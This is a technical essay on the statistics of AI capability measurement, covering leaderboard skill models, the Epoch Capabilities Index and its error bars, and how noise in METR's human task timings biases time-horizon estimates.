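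The theorem applies when the number of families is very large, and 170 may or may not be enough. Cai and colleagues also ran simulations on synthetic data. Simulating from the assumed model is a good way to test whether the normal approximation works with 100 or 200 families. But the simulated families are independent, each anchor measures only one skill, and errors are unrelated across benchmarks, so coverage close to 95% would be no evidence that the intervals work when these assumptions fail. The coverage would also be for the scaling parameters, so an evaluator who wants to estimate one model's capability needs a different check.

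Cai and colleagues left out the larger models from several families, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, and predicted their scores from the smaller ones. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores. This is encouraging, but the test involved only about ten models, several of them closely related. The intervals were much wider for GPQA and MuSR than for most other benchmarks. Most of their width came from the spread of scores around the expected value, so knowing the slopes more precisely would hardly narrow them.

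Accurate prediction doesn't show that the four skills are real. In another comparison, a simple formula with no latent skills, based on training compute and a separate starting level for each model family, had an average error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the two-skill version of Cai and colleagues' model. An interval for θ can't be checked this way, because θ is never observed.

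### Near-duplicates as false replication

The 170 families are not independent pieces of evidence. Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned model as a different family from its base because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict, so Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct are two families. They also list calme-2.1-qwen2, calme-2.2-qwen2 and several more in the same series as separate families, although the names suggest successive fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen2. If Qwen2 is unusually good for its size, all of them probably will be too.

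Suppose an analyst has 160 families with one model each, but they are really four fine-tunes of each of 40 base models. The fine-tunes have the same size and training data as their base, and their family effects have a correlation of 0.8. By the design-effect formula for clustered questions, the variance of an estimated slope is

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.8 = 3.4

times what the analyst calculates. The 160 families contain about as much information as 47 independent ones. The correct interval is 1.8 times as wide as the reported one, and the reported 95% interval contains the true slope about 71% of the time.

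Now suppose people upload more fine-tunes until each base model has ten. The analyst counts 400 families and reports a standard error 37% smaller than before. But the true standard error has fallen by only 2%, because there are still 40 base models, so coverage drops to about 51%.

Nobody knows the right factor for the actual leaderboard, but a factor of 1.8 would change some conclusions. The 95% interval for the effect of training tokens on reasoning runs from 0.14 to 0.75. With a standard error 1.8 times as large, it would run from about −0.1 to 1.0, so we could no longer rule out zero effect. The effect of model size on common sense would still be clearly positive.

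Hardy and colleagues take the problem more seriously and warn that such "pseudo-replication" exaggerates precision. Their regression includes an effect for each contributor, which adjusts for the similarity between models from the same account. It adjusts less for the similarity between models from the many accounts that fine-tune the same base model, because their main specification has no separate effect for architecture.

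Their way of combining results also introduces false replication. They fit the regression to 500 random sets of questions and calculate the standard error of the combined slope as if the 500 estimates were independent, although the same models answer the questions every time. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.10, the combined standard error would be 0.0045, and using 2,000 sets would halve that without adding any models. This might be a reasonable measure of the uncertainty from choosing questions, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having these particular models.

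A better approach is to group models by their base model and resample whole groups, as one would resample passages with all their questions. That would leave far fewer than 170 groups, which would make the normal approximation less reliable. The groups would still not be fully independent, because a merged model can have parents in several groups, and a model trained on the output of another company's model inherits some of that model's strengths and mistakes.

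## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Unlike the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the models that most people want to compare have not all answered the same questions. Few evaluators run this year's models on benchmarks from 2019, and models from 2023 would fail almost every problem on today's hardest tests. The ECI assumes a single latent capability and links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

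### Linking tests through shared models

Suppose four models took one or both of two benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested |
| B | 50% | 12% |
| C | 88% | 50% |
| D | not tested | 88% |

The analyst gives the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each model's capability then equals the log-odds of its score on that benchmark, which is −1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. On the hard benchmark, B and C have log-odds of −2 and 0. Their capabilities also differ by 2, so the hard benchmark has a slope of 1, and its difficulty is 2 because C scores 50% there. D's score of 88% on the hard benchmark implies a capability of 4. Although A and D have no benchmark in common, the analyst can conclude that D is 5 units ahead of A.

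The conclusion depends heavily on B and C. If C had scored 60% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's slope would be 1.2 and its difficulty 1.7, and D's estimated capability would fall from 4 to 3.3 even with D's score unchanged. When a link is wrong, the estimates for all the models that depend on it shift together.

Ho and colleagues solved the same problem for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. They think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the models tested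 on them still score near the bottom of the curve.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current index, which keeps the S-shaped curve but replaces least squares with a full probability model. The expected score is

p = σ(α(θ − D))

and the observed score follows a beta distribution around it, as in Cai and colleagues' model:

score ~ Beta(pκ, (1 − p)κ), where κ = 1/(4s²) − 1

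The standard deviation is 2s√(p(1 − p)), so the noise level s is the standard deviation for a model that should score 50%. With s = 0.1, a benchmark is as noisy as a test of 25 independent questions. Each benchmark has its own s, estimated from the data.

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability θ and difficulty D | Uniform from −50 to 50 |
| Slope α | Lognormal with median 1 and log standard deviation τ |
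| Noise level s | Lognormal with median s₀ and log standard deviation ω, cut off at 0.5 |
| τ and ω | Lognormal with median 0.5 |
| s₀ | Lognormal with median 0.1 |

Two constraints fix the origin and unit during fitting: the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one. The computer then produces thousands of posterior draws, each a complete set of plausible values for every parameter. It converts each draw to the published scale with

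ECI = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 always at 150. The published score is the average over the draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Because the prior on capability is flat, it doesn't pull the estimate for an unusually strong model towards the average. The prior on slopes matters more. With τ at 0.5, a slope below a tenth of the typical one is more than four standard deviations from the centre of the prior. The prior therefore acts as a soft version of the minimum slope needed to get finite intervals from weak data. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, which excludes models whose scores are nearly all outside that range.

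### Three kinds of error bar

Ho and colleagues drew each model's error bars by moving its capability away from the estimate until the loss minimised in the fit rose by 5%. These error bars show how sensitive the loss is to the model's capability, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

We can roughly compare the bar with a confidence interval. Suppose the errors all have the same variance, the loss is the total over all 1,324 scores, and the other parameters stay fixed. There are 253 free parameters, so the minimum loss is about 1,071 times the error variance, and a 5% rise is about 54 times the error variance. Moving a capability by k standard errors raises the loss by k² times the error variance. The bar therefore extends about 7.3 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval. The standard error here ignores all uncertainty about the benchmarks,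 so the bar is less cautious than this comparison suggests. Oddly, if Epoch AI doubled the data by adding unrelated models, the bars for the old models would become about 40% longer.

A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, refits the index on 500 bootstrap samples. Bootstrap intervals are approximate confidence intervals, and the errors they account for depend on what the analyst resamples. Resampling individual scores treats them as independent, but resampling groups of related benchmarks would account for some of the errors they share.

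The 90% intervals published with that analysis appear to be percentile bootstrap intervals, because many are very lopsided. GPT-4o mini, for example, has a score of 126.9 and an interval from 121.0 to 128.7, and most models just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the same pattern. If most refits put a model below its published score, the fitting method may be biased downwards, and the true value is then probably above the published score. In that case, a percentile interval extends in the wrong direction. A standard alternative is to reflect the interval around the estimate, which gives 125.2 to 132.8 for GPT-4o mini.

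The current credible intervals have the most explicit meaning, which is that the capability is in the range with 90% probability, given the statistical model, the priors and the data. Epoch AI checks that separate runs of the sampling program agree and produce enough effectively independent draws. These checks are good evidence that the program computes the posterior correctly, but Epoch AI reports no test of the intervals' coverage.

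One could test coverage by simulating models with known capabilities, fitting the index to their scores, and counting how often the intervals contain the true capabilities. A useful simulation would include models with two skills, developers who withhold bad results, and the same pattern of missing scores as the real data.

### Errors outside the interval

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have zero-width intervals because they are the anchors. Claude Fable 5 would have one too if it were chosen as an anchor, even with no new data about it. Fixing the anchors' values moves uncertainty into the other models' intervals, as fixing WinoGrande's difficulty does. This uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors because they also set the unit. If the estimated gap between them is 5% too large, a model placed 12 points above GPT-5 should be 12.6 points above it, but a model placed 1 point above should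 be only 1.05 points above. In the September data, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is at 149.6, and 17.8 points wide for LLaMA-7B, which is at 96.0. The anchors are only part of the reason, because older models also have fewer informative benchmark scores.

In its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it plans to keep the two anchor models' scores at 130 and 150 as benchmarks change. This keeps the numbers familiar, but the capability they represent can still change. If either anchor model were trained on benchmark questions, that would also distort the scale for every other model.

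The likelihood treats a model's scores as independent given θ, but the leaderboard data suggest that scores depend on several capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and to fall short on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. An index with many coding benchmarks will therefore favour Claude, and its interval will not reflect how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks.

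Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with how benchmarks enter the fit. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight and narrow the interval, even though there are no new questions. For a model with eight equally informative benchmarks, counting one of them twice would cut the calculated standard error by about 6%.

When a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which pushes scores upwards. If four settings differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best result will on average be about 3 points too high. Some of the difference between settings is real. In earlier index data from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it, and a buyer may reasonably care about the better configuration. But the fit cannot separate that improvement from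 luck, and models tested in more settings get more chances at a high score.

Developers also choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that they may publish only flattering ones. It says that it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. This surely reduces the bias, but an interval can still contain the truth much less often than it should, even when half the scores are free of this selection. Suppose a model has eight equally informative scores, four from independent testers and four from a developer that published only results above the model's true expected score. The mean of the eight scores is then too high, on average, by slightly more than its calculated standard error, and a nominal 90% interval contains the truth only about 73% of the time.

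Epoch AI agrees that the index will overestimate some models because they were trained to do well on particular benchmarks. It adds that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may do more of this training, so the index may understate how far behind those models are. This is a fair warning about the direction of the error, but nobody can adjust the interval for that error without an estimate of its size.

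### Why a difference needs the joint posterior

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models top the index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on the organisation's own work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a separate index for software engineering, Astra scored 164, three points below Fable, so a different mix of benchmarks could have reversed the order. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October issue). Epoch AI explains that each update refits all the data together, so a model's score may shift even if nobody has retested it.

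The September data from Epoch AI also include intervals for the models that led at the time.

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |

Fable 5's interval overlaps with GPT-5.4 Pro's, but that doesn't settle whether Fable is ahead. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

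Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance does not appear in the separate intervals. If hard benchmarks are slightly easier than the fit implies, both models' scores are too high, and the error largely cancels when we subtract them.

If the errors are roughly normal, the intervals in the table imply standard errors of about 2.0 for Fable 5 and 1.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The uncertainty in Fable's lead of 3.9 points also depends on the correlation between the two errors, which the table doesn't give. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval for the lead would run from −0.2 to 8.0. If they had a correlation of 0.8, it would run from 2.0 to 5.9, and Fable would be clearly ahead.

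An analyst can compare two models by subtracting one's capability from the other's within each posterior draw and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences. Suppose five draws put model A at 160, 161, 163, 164 and 166, and the same five put model B at 159, 160, 162, 163 and 165. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but A is one point ahead in every draw.

Comparing two models' separate intervals isn't always too cautious. When one model scores above GPT-5 and the other below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an error in the gap between these two anchors moves the models' scores in opposite directions. This makes the covariance of the scores more negative, so their difference may be less certain than it would be if the errors were independent.

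### Ranks and average coverage

The ranks on a leaderboard are also estimates. To build a confidence set for one model's rank, an analyst computes a confidence interval for its difference from each rival, making the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once with the stated probability. The best rank in the set is one plus the number of rivals that are clearly ahead. The worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly behind.

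The September list has around 200 models, and splitting a 10% error rate over 200 comparisons raises the critical value from 1.64 to about 3.5. The 90% set for Fable 5's rank would run from 1st to 7th if the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.8, but it would extend beyond 20th if the errors were independent. I assumed these correlations, so neither set is a finding about Fable, but they show how much the confidence set for a rank can depend on error correlations, which the leaderboard doesn't report.

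With many models, 90% coverage can mean two things. The stricter meaning requires each model's interval to contain its true capability at least 90% of the time. Average coverage requires only that, on average, 90% of the intervals contain their model's true capability. Suppose 180 of 200 models have intervals with 95% coverage and the other 20 have intervals with 45% coverage. Average coverage is exactly 90%, but if the 20 are the newest models, the intervals readers most need miss the true capability 55% of the time.

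Average coverage is easier to guarantee, and it is the usual aim when analysts improve noisy estimates by shrinking them towards a common mean. The standard intervals for shrunken estimates assume that the true values are normally distributed. When the data are very noisy, such an interval is close to the overall mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the true values. For some distributions, up to 26% of the true values lie outside that range, so a nominal 95% interval can have average coverage of only 74%. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) widens the intervals just enough to guarantee 95% average coverage whatever the distribution of true values. The method still requires a correct standard error for each estimate, so it would not repair an index that ignores shared errors.

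Neither kind of coverage applies to whichever model ranks first. If four models were equally capable and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the highest estimate would be about 1.2 points too high on average. An interval for the top-ranked model has to account for the possibility that it may rank first only because its estimate is too high.

### Four skills with few scores

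In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a Bayesian version of the index that estimates four skills. They also added nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores for estimating the four skills.

At first, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of skills. The researchers added a rule that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, along with similar rules for other human groups, but the results still varied between runs. The runs produced the same set of skills only after the researchers added a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. The resulting skills correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests.

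This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single capability did, which is good evidence against the one-dimensional index. The names and values of the skills are less certain, because they depend on the added assumptions. The expectation of improvement also pulls the estimates for a new model with few scores towards values predicted from its predecessors, so the intervals may be least reliable for a release that breaks the pattern.

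Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well but put the human groups, on average, 2.7 units lower on agentic tasks. Under the majority solution, the best models were only just reaching skilled generalists on these tasks, while under the second they were close to passing every human group. The main results come from the six runs that agreed, so an interval from them leaves out this disagreement. The majority solution does not necessarily have a posterior probability of 60%, because the number of runs that reach a solution depends partly on where they start.

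The researchers also checked their predictions for individual scores. The actual scores fell near the middle of the predictive intervals too often, so the intervals were too wide. The main index has no calibration test like this one, but this test covers only observed scores. Both solutions can predict those scores well and still give different estimates of the skills.

### Rates of progress

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. To forecast the next leading model's score, it fits the trend in each of the 500 bootstrap samples and adds the scatter of past models around the line. The forecast for 1 October 2026 was 166.4, with a 90% prediction interval of 163.0 to 172.1. Lee's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra is well inside that interval,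 but one successful forecast is little evidence that the intervals have the stated coverage.

Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration in their own data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, with the break in April 2024. They also simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, which seems right given that error rate.

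Another use of the scores is to estimate how quickly developers learn to train models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues assume that

θ = k ln F + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values of 0.297 and 0.168 give a factor of about 6. But k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the separate families give factors of 5, 4 and 20. The 95% interval for each family allows for uncertainty in the trend of b but treats k as exact. Since k is in the denominator, small errors in it matter a great deal, and Ho and colleagues' overall range of 1 to 50 is a better guide to what the data can support.

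### The dispute over spacing

All these rates assume that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI argues in its FAQ that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though it adds that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing is essentially a product of the statistical model. On a single benchmark, the logistic curve makes the step from 88% to 95% about as large as the step from 50% to 73%. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% would make the first step less than a third as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and got almost identical fits (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868), so we can't determine from the benchmark scores which spacing is right.

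Changing the curve probably matters less for the whole index than for one benchmark, because a model that scores near the top of an easy benchmark often scores in the middle of a harder one. The assumption that all benchmarks share the same curve shape, differing only in difficulty and slope, matters more. Without it, we could stretch the scale below the 2024 break by a factor of 14/6, which would remove the acceleration without changing the order of the models.

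According to the essay, the acceleration could be an artefact of a change in the benchmarks. Around 2024, benchmark makers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models, so the general capability measured by the index may have shifted towards those skills. Benchmarks released since then also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks could simply be better at separating models, in which case the fit correctly allows for the steeper slopes.

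The objection seems right that the scores alone support claims about the order of models much better than claims about the relative sizes of the gaps between them. No confidence interval for a gap accounts for uncertainty about the choice of curve. Public impressions are not a reliable check either. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people thought the earlier advance was larger. They suggest that this mismatch may be due to sparse data on the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable.

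### Translating points into hours

An outside yardstick would give the points a meaning. Ho and colleagues use the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models with both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

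time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69θ − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 on the original scale corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, and an increase of 0.19 doubles the horizon. On the current scale, a doubling required about 5 points when the index launched, according to Epoch AI.

The combined index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did, which supports the idea that the index measures something broader than success on one test. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models.

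Even with an R² of 0.85, the prediction for a single model can be far off. If the natural logarithm of the horizon has a standard deviation of 1.8 across the models (a factor of six), the prediction error has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and a 95% prediction interval runs from a quarter of the predicted horizon to four times it. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reports a later mapping with an R² of 0.92, which predicted a horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while METR estimated 4.9 hours.

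The linear mapping between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon can't establish that equal steps in the index are equal steps in capability, because one can also doubt that each doubling in task length is an equal step. If the horizon is measured in hours instead, the gaps between the same models are much larger at the top than at the bottom. The mapping is still useful for converting between the two scales.

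## METR's time horizon, where task difficulty is itself measured with error

The Epoch index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores. METR instead measures difficulty by timing people on each task, so a model's 50% time horizon is measured in hours. But the human times are noisy, which can bias the horizon as well as make it less precise.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. They range from picking out a shell script in a list of four files, which takes a person 3 seconds, to software projects that take many hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Write x for the logarithm (base 2) of a task's human time, so that one unit of x is one doubling. The fitted curve is

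chance of success = σ(β(h − x))

where h is the log of the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve again, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Kwa and colleagues fit h and β by logistic regression, separately for each model, and give a task from a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n. The 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon, so a flatter curve lowers it.

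The confidence interval for METR's time horizon comes from a three-level percentile bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It accounts for chance variation in the attempts and in which tasks are in the suite, but it treats each recorded human time as exact.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Estimates of long horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite was then longer than 30 hours, so the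 upper end of that interval depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### How METR times people

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. The recorded time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues had 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the original suite, and 286 succeeded. A researcher estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing. Every task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was assigned eight hours because that was the time limit for people working on it.

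The suite later grew to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that typically about four people attempted each task, and that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra adds that such estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the noise in its task times. On a natural log scale, a single person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the task's typical value, and a researcher's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.05. About 80% of single timings are therefore within a factor of 3 of that value, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful timings would halve the first standard deviation. These figures assume normal errors on the log scale, but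 Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who fitted the individual timings, found a long upper tail and far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

Discarding failed attempts causes an error that doesn't average out. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and two others give up but would have needed 8 hours each. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.8 hours, but the geometric mean for all four people is 4.8. People fail more often on long tasks, so the error is nonclassical, and it makes the models' horizons look too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%. It's hard to know how much of that increase to believe, because Kwa and colleagues say that many people gave up out of boredom, for lack of expertise, or because the payment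 scheme rewarded moving on. Such failures are weak evidence of a task's length.

The times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues took a few problems from one of METR's own code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times better, so a horizon of 27 hours probably means 27 hours for a capable newcomer.

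### Classical error stretches the scale

Suppose the recorded log length is w = x + u, where x is the true log length and u is classical error. In an ordinary regression, this error would shrink the slope, as the first section showed. Here it also shifts the point where the curve crosses 50%, which the analyst wants to estimate.

Let x and u be normal, let μ be the mean of x, and let ρ be the reliability ratio of the recorded lengths. Among tasks that share a recorded length w, the true log lengths are then normal with mean

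E[x | w] = μ + ρ(w − μ)

A task with a very long recorded time is probably shorter than it looks, because the people who attempted it were probably slow. The success curve is symmetric around h, so the model completes half of the tasks recorded at w when their true lengths centre on h. Setting the mean equal to h gives

w = μ + (h − μ)/ρ

An analyst who ignores the error will report a horizon whose distance from the average task, measured in doublings, is 1/ρ times the true distance. Suppose the average task takes 30 minutes, ρ is 0.9 and the model's true horizon is 8 hours, which is four doublings above the average. The reported horizon will be 4/0.9 = 4.44 doublings above the average, or 10.9 hours, which is 36% too long.

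Measurement error also flattens the curve. Suppose the true log lengths have a standard deviation of 3 doublings, so the error has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, and the model's true 80% horizon is 2 hours. When recorded length rises by one doubling, average true length rises by only 0.9 doublings, and true lengths scatter around that average. Both effects widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, from 2 doublings to about 2.4. The reported 80% horizon is therefore 2.4 doublings below the reported 50% horizon of 10.9 hours, or about 2 hours. This is almost exactly right because the overestimate of the 50% horizon offsets the wider gap. For a weaker model with a true 50% horizon of 30 minutes, the reported 50% horizon is correct, so nothing offsets the wider gap, and the reported 80% horizon is about 5.6 minutes instead of 7.5.

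METR's published spreads suggest how large the problem could be. With the same spread of true task lengths, the 8-hour horizon would come out 10% too long if every task had four successful timings, and 48% too long if every task had one. If every length were a researcher's estimate with classical error, the horizon would come out twice as long as it should.

These numbers depend on a bell-shaped distribution of task lengths, which METR's suite doesn't have. A more general formula needs only the error to be normal:

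E[x | w] = w + Var(u) × f′(w)/f(w)

Here f is the density of recorded log lengths. Where the suite has about the same number of tasks at neighboring lengths, f′ is near zero and the recorded lengths are right on average. Near the upper end, the number of tasks drops quickly, and the few that remain are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. That should reduce the bias for a model with a 12-hour horizon, but models near the new upper end will have the same bias.

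Defining the horizon in recorded time avoids the correction. Nguyen and Fithian do this and deliberately set aside whether the human times are accurate. The uncorrected curve then predicts success well on another task that METR has timed in the same way. But most people who quote a horizon in hours mean hours of real work.

### Estimated times and Berkson error

A researcher's estimate may contain a different kind of error. Suppose the researcher assigns 8 hours to a group of similar tasks, whose true lengths then scatter around 8 hours:

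x = w + e

where e is unrelated to the assigned value w. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson. Under classical error the recorded value scatters around the truth, whereas here the truth scatters around the recorded value.

Berkson error does not bias the 50% horizon. If e is symmetric, the true lengths of tasks assigned w centre on w, so the model completes half of them when w = h. The curve still flattens, because each assigned length covers a mixture of easier and harder tasks. If e has a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logs, or about 1.5 doublings, a true gap of 2 doublings between the 50% and 80% horizons is estimated as about 2.4, which makes the 80% horizon about a quarter too low.

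Classical error is the natural model for measured times, because a few people's times vary around the task's typical time. The RE-Bench tasks have close to pure Berkson error, since they are all assigned the same length. Other estimates probably contain both kinds of error. A careful researcher who is unsure about a task will guess near the usual length for tasks of that kind, which produces Berkson error. A researcher who reads too much into superficial signs of difficulty will make guesses that are too extreme, which creates the same problem as classical error.

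METR could check whether the error in its estimates is closer to Berkson or classical. Some tasks have both an earlier estimate and successful timings, so METR could regress the log of the timing on the log of the estimate for those tasks. A slope near 1 would point to Berkson error, and a slope well below 1 to a large classical component. Noise in the timings wouldn't bias the slope, because the timings are the outcome variable. The published figure of 1.05 can't distinguish the two kinds of error, because it gives only the size of the disagreement between estimates and timings.

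### Re-estimates of one horizon

METR's March note corrects for the error by a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst adds further noise to the human times, with k times the variance of the noise already there, and sees how the horizon changes. The analyst then follows the trend back to k = −1, where no noise would remain. METR assumes that the horizon grows exponentially with k. Under the normal model above, the log of the reported horizon is

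μ + (h − μ)(1 + (1 + k) Var(u)/Var(x))

which is a straight line in k, so METR's assumption would be exactly right. It is less secure with heavy-tailed errors and an uneven set of tasks. The method also treats the researchers' estimates as having classical error, so it will overcorrect the 50% horizon if much of that error is Berkson.

The table gives METR's results for Opus 4.6, some of them worked out from the percentage changes in the note.

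| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Same slope β for every model | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Same slope, corrected for noise | 7.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

The correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36% and barely changes the 80% horizon, much as in the worked example for a model far above the average task. It has little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. But when METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR concludes that it can't rule out any true reduction between 0% and 60%.

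Using one slope for all models changes the horizon estimates almost as much as the noise correction does, and the case for it is stronger. METR tested each version by predicting a model's results on task families left out of the fit, and the common slope predicted best. With a separate slope for each model, the fit is very sensitive to careless failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on a task that takes seconds, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

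The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR calls it the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions, and the bootstrap does account for it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12.0 to 7.2 hours before any noise correction, and almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so the drop seems to show how much a few long tasks can change the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* gives an earlier example, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It had failed all six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the curve down.

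Researchers agree less about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This seems doubtful, because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the variation should already have flattened the curve. Most of METR's own alternative analyses also raise the 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, though noise in the human times accounts for some of that gap.

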